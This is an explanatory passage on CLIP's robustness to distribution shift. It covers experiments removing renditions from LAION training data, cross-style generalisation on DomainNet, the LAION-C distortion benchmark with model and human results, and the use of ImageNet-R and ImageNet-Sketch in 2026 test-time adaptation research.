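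Removing renditions from the training data had much less effect on robustness to the other natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, the model trained on LAION-Natural had about the same effective robustness as one trained on ordinary LAION images. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the LAION-Natural model's effective robustness was much lower and close to that of ResNets trained on ImageNet. CLIP's advantage on photographs of household objects therefore needs a different explanation from its advantage on drawings.

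The group also filtered renditions out of ImageNet, leaving about a million natural images, and trained ResNet-50s on the filtered and unfiltered versions. Accuracy on renditions was nearly the same for both. The few renditions in ImageNet therefore do not seem to help, and ImageNet-R remains a fair test of how models trained only on ImageNet handle unfamiliar styles.

The results show that renditions in the training data can have a very large effect, which also supports Basart and colleagues' decision to treat their Instagram-pretrained network separately. But nobody has repeated the test with the Instagram data.

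### How many renditions a model needs

When the total number of training images is fixed, replacing natural images with renditions improves accuracy on renditions but eventually lowers accuracy on natural images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for the mixture with the best combined accuracy. In the text, they recommend a ratio of renditions to natural images between 1:3 and 1:1, but the caption of the corresponding figure gives a range of 1:1 to 3:1. The best range was similar for training sets of different sizes.

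Another experiment added renditions to a fixed set of natural images. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Training on natural images therefore helps a network classify renditions, but a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of natural images.

### How much generalisation is left

The model trained on LAION-Natural still recognised 17.8% of the cleaned renditions. Random guessing would score 0.5% or less, since each test has at least 200 classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues nevertheless claim in their abstract that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new styles. On their project page, they write more cautiously that CLIP's performance is "significantly influenced" by renditions in its training set, which fits these results better.

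How much accuracy remains depends on where one draws the line between a photograph and a rendition. In 2023 the group avoided this experiment partly because they saw no clear way to draw that line. They asked, for example, whether a tattoo or a small sketch on a real object should count as a sketch. The texture rule gives an answer, but other rules would also be reasonable. A photograph of a plush toy has plenty of fine texture, yet Basart and colleagues deliberately collected toys for ImageNet-R. A stricter definition of "natural" would remove more toys and sculptures from the training data and might lower accuracy further.

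The LAION-Natural experiment also removes all styles of rendition together, so it cannot show whether paintings help a model recognise sketches. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues tested this on a smaller scale in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained CLIP models mainly on ImageNet-Captions, the captioned photographs that Fang and colleagues had collected, and added chosen parts of DomainNet. They then tested every model on sketches of the same held-out classes, with all of DomainNet's classes as answer options.

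| Training images | Accuracy on sketches of held-out classes (%) |
|---|---|
| Photographs only | 19.5 |
| Photographs and sketches of other classes among the answer options | 19.2 |
| Photographs and sketches of classes not among the answer options | 27.1 |
| Photographs and four other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Photographs, four other styles and sketches of other classes among the answer options | 28.1 |
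| Photographs, four other styles and sketches of classes not among the answer options | 36.9 |
| Photographs, other styles and sketches that include the held-out classes | 44.3 |

Training on clip art, infographics, paintings and doodles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, although the model had seen no sketches from DomainNet. That is over 40% of the difference between training on photographs alone and training on sketches of the tested classes. A model can therefore generalise from some styles of rendition to another, which a split between natural images and renditions does not show.

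Adding sketches of other classes sometimes made the model worse. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut, that any sketch must show one of the classes it had seen as sketches. To test this, they used ImageNet-Sketch drawings of objects outside the answer options. Accuracy rose by about 8 points without the other styles and about 9 points with them, as the shortcut explanation predicts.

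Kempf and colleagues suggest that the 2023 pruning experiment worked in a similar way. The pruned model could combine what it had learned from photographs of dogs with what it had learned from sketches of other things. This ability, called compositional generalisation, would explain why accuracy stayed high after the closest matches were removed. They say that ruling out other explanations would take more work.

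This ability has limits. On DomainNet's doodles, one of their models correctly classified 50.7% of images from classes it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7% from classes it had not. Using captions that did not mention the style did not help. The group compared the networks' internal computations and found that the model's processing of doodles had less in common with its processing of other styles.

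CLIP models also consistently outperformed ordinary classifiers in these experiments, whereas Fang and colleagues had found no extra robustness from captions. Kempf and colleagues suggest that richer captions could explain the difference, but they did not test this separately. Their training sets had between about 0.5 and 10 million images, so it is unclear how much of the pattern holds for CLIP trained at full scale.

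### LAION-C and distortions that are rare online

One response to contaminated tests is to build new ones from images that a web-trained model is unlikely to have seen. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, did this for distorted photographs, because noise, blur and the other corruptions in ImageNet-C are common online. LAION-C uses six artificial distortions:

- **Mosaic** replaces each square of the image with a small picture of similar colour.
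- **Vertical Lines** redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- **Glitched** shifts parts of the image sideways and misaligns its colours.
- **Luminance Checkerboard** makes alternate squares much lighter or darker.
- **Geometric Shapes** covers the image with overlapping shapes.
- **Stickers** covers it with small patches from other photographs.

Each distortion has five strengths. The researchers combined 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, and used 273 photographs from each category. This gives 131,040 distorted images.

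The evidence that these distortions are unfamiliar is reasonable but indirect. Li and colleagues found that the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much two collections of images differ, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, compared with about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. They also note that models do worse on LAION-C, but a test can be hard for other reasons. At the highest strength, for example, stickers hide about 92% of the object. Photo mosaics and glitch art also exist online, so some models may have seen images a little like the ones in LAION-C.

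The group tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose models from 2024 (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and 19 people. The people saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose a category. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five strengths. EVA is a very large vision transformer.

| | Luminance (%) | Shapes (%) | Stickers (%) | Mosaic (%) | Glitched (%) | Vertical Lines (%) | All six (%) |
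|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.4 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 67.5 |
| OpenAI's large CLIP, fine-tuned | 98.6 | 55.4 | 22.4 | 52.6 | 68.2 | 49.8 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 54.2 | 36.5 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 45.4 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.4 | 60.9 | 38.1 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 37.0 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 7.0 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 |
| Best person | 63.4 | 40.4 | 35.7 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 55.2 |
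| Average person | 53.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

EVA beat the best human score by 12 points overall. If LAION-C's distortions are rare online, modern models have become better at handling unfamiliar images, not just corruptions they have already seen. The human comparison is less decisive than it looks because each participant seems to have seen only two of the six distortions. The best human score therefore probably combines the top scores of several people, each chosen from a group of about six.

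The models' lead also comes from three distortions: the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. On the other three, the best human scores were higher than EVA's, although the average person scored 10 points below EVA on Vertical Lines. Li and colleagues think that some models identify heavily covered objects from the visible bits of background, which people may not use in the same way. Models and people tended to make mistakes on different images. EVA was also pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images, so covered objects were not completely new to it.

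Another experiment shows how much familiarity with a distortion can help. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions. Its average accuracy rose from about 57% to 88%, even though the test photographs were new to it. This domain contamination was deliberate, but it could also happen unintentionally now that LAION-C is public. If similar images enter future training sets, LAION-C scores will become as hard to interpret as CLIP's scores on ImageNet-R.

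LAION-C replaces ImageNet-C rather than ImageNet-R. A high score on it shows that a model can recognise badly distorted photographs, but not whether it could learn from photographs alone to recognise drawings.

### How researchers use the test sets in 2026

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch remain standard tests for CLIP, especially in research on test-time adaptation, which adjusts a model's predictions during testing using only the unlabelled test images. For example, a method may make several altered copies of an image and adjust the prompts to make CLIP's predictions for the copies more confident.

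Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 such methods. Without adaptation, their CLIP model scored 66.7% on ImageNet, 74.0% on ImageNet-R and 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. The best methods raised accuracy to 79.3% on ImageNet-R and 52.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. The paper classes both sets as natural shifts and reports how far average accuracy falls below accuracy on ordinary ImageNet. *RADC* (2026), which introduces another adaptation method, also uses ImageNet as the in-distribution reference and includes both sets in an "OOD average". *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes the sketches as a severe domain shift.

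These labels fit models trained on ImageNet, but they are misleading for CLIP. ImageNet is not CLIP's training distribution, and if OpenAI's web images resemble LAION, CLIP also saw millions of renditions. Its scores on the two tests are also hard to compare because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and ImageNet-R has 200. CLIP scores 7 points higher on ImageNet-R, but this doesn't show that renditions are easier for it to classify than photographs.

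The scores are still useful for comparing adaptation methods. All the methods start from the same CLIP model, so differences in training data cannot explain why one does better than another. A rise from 74.0% to 79.3% on ImageNet-R shows that adaptation helps CLIP classify renditions, but not that the method would help with a style missing from the training data.

Researchers can test that with either new data or a different model. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that CLIP has probably seen most existing styles and calls for harder tests on data that is new to it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues released their CLIP models trained on LAION-Natural, so researchers can also keep the old tests and use a model that has seen few images like those in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.
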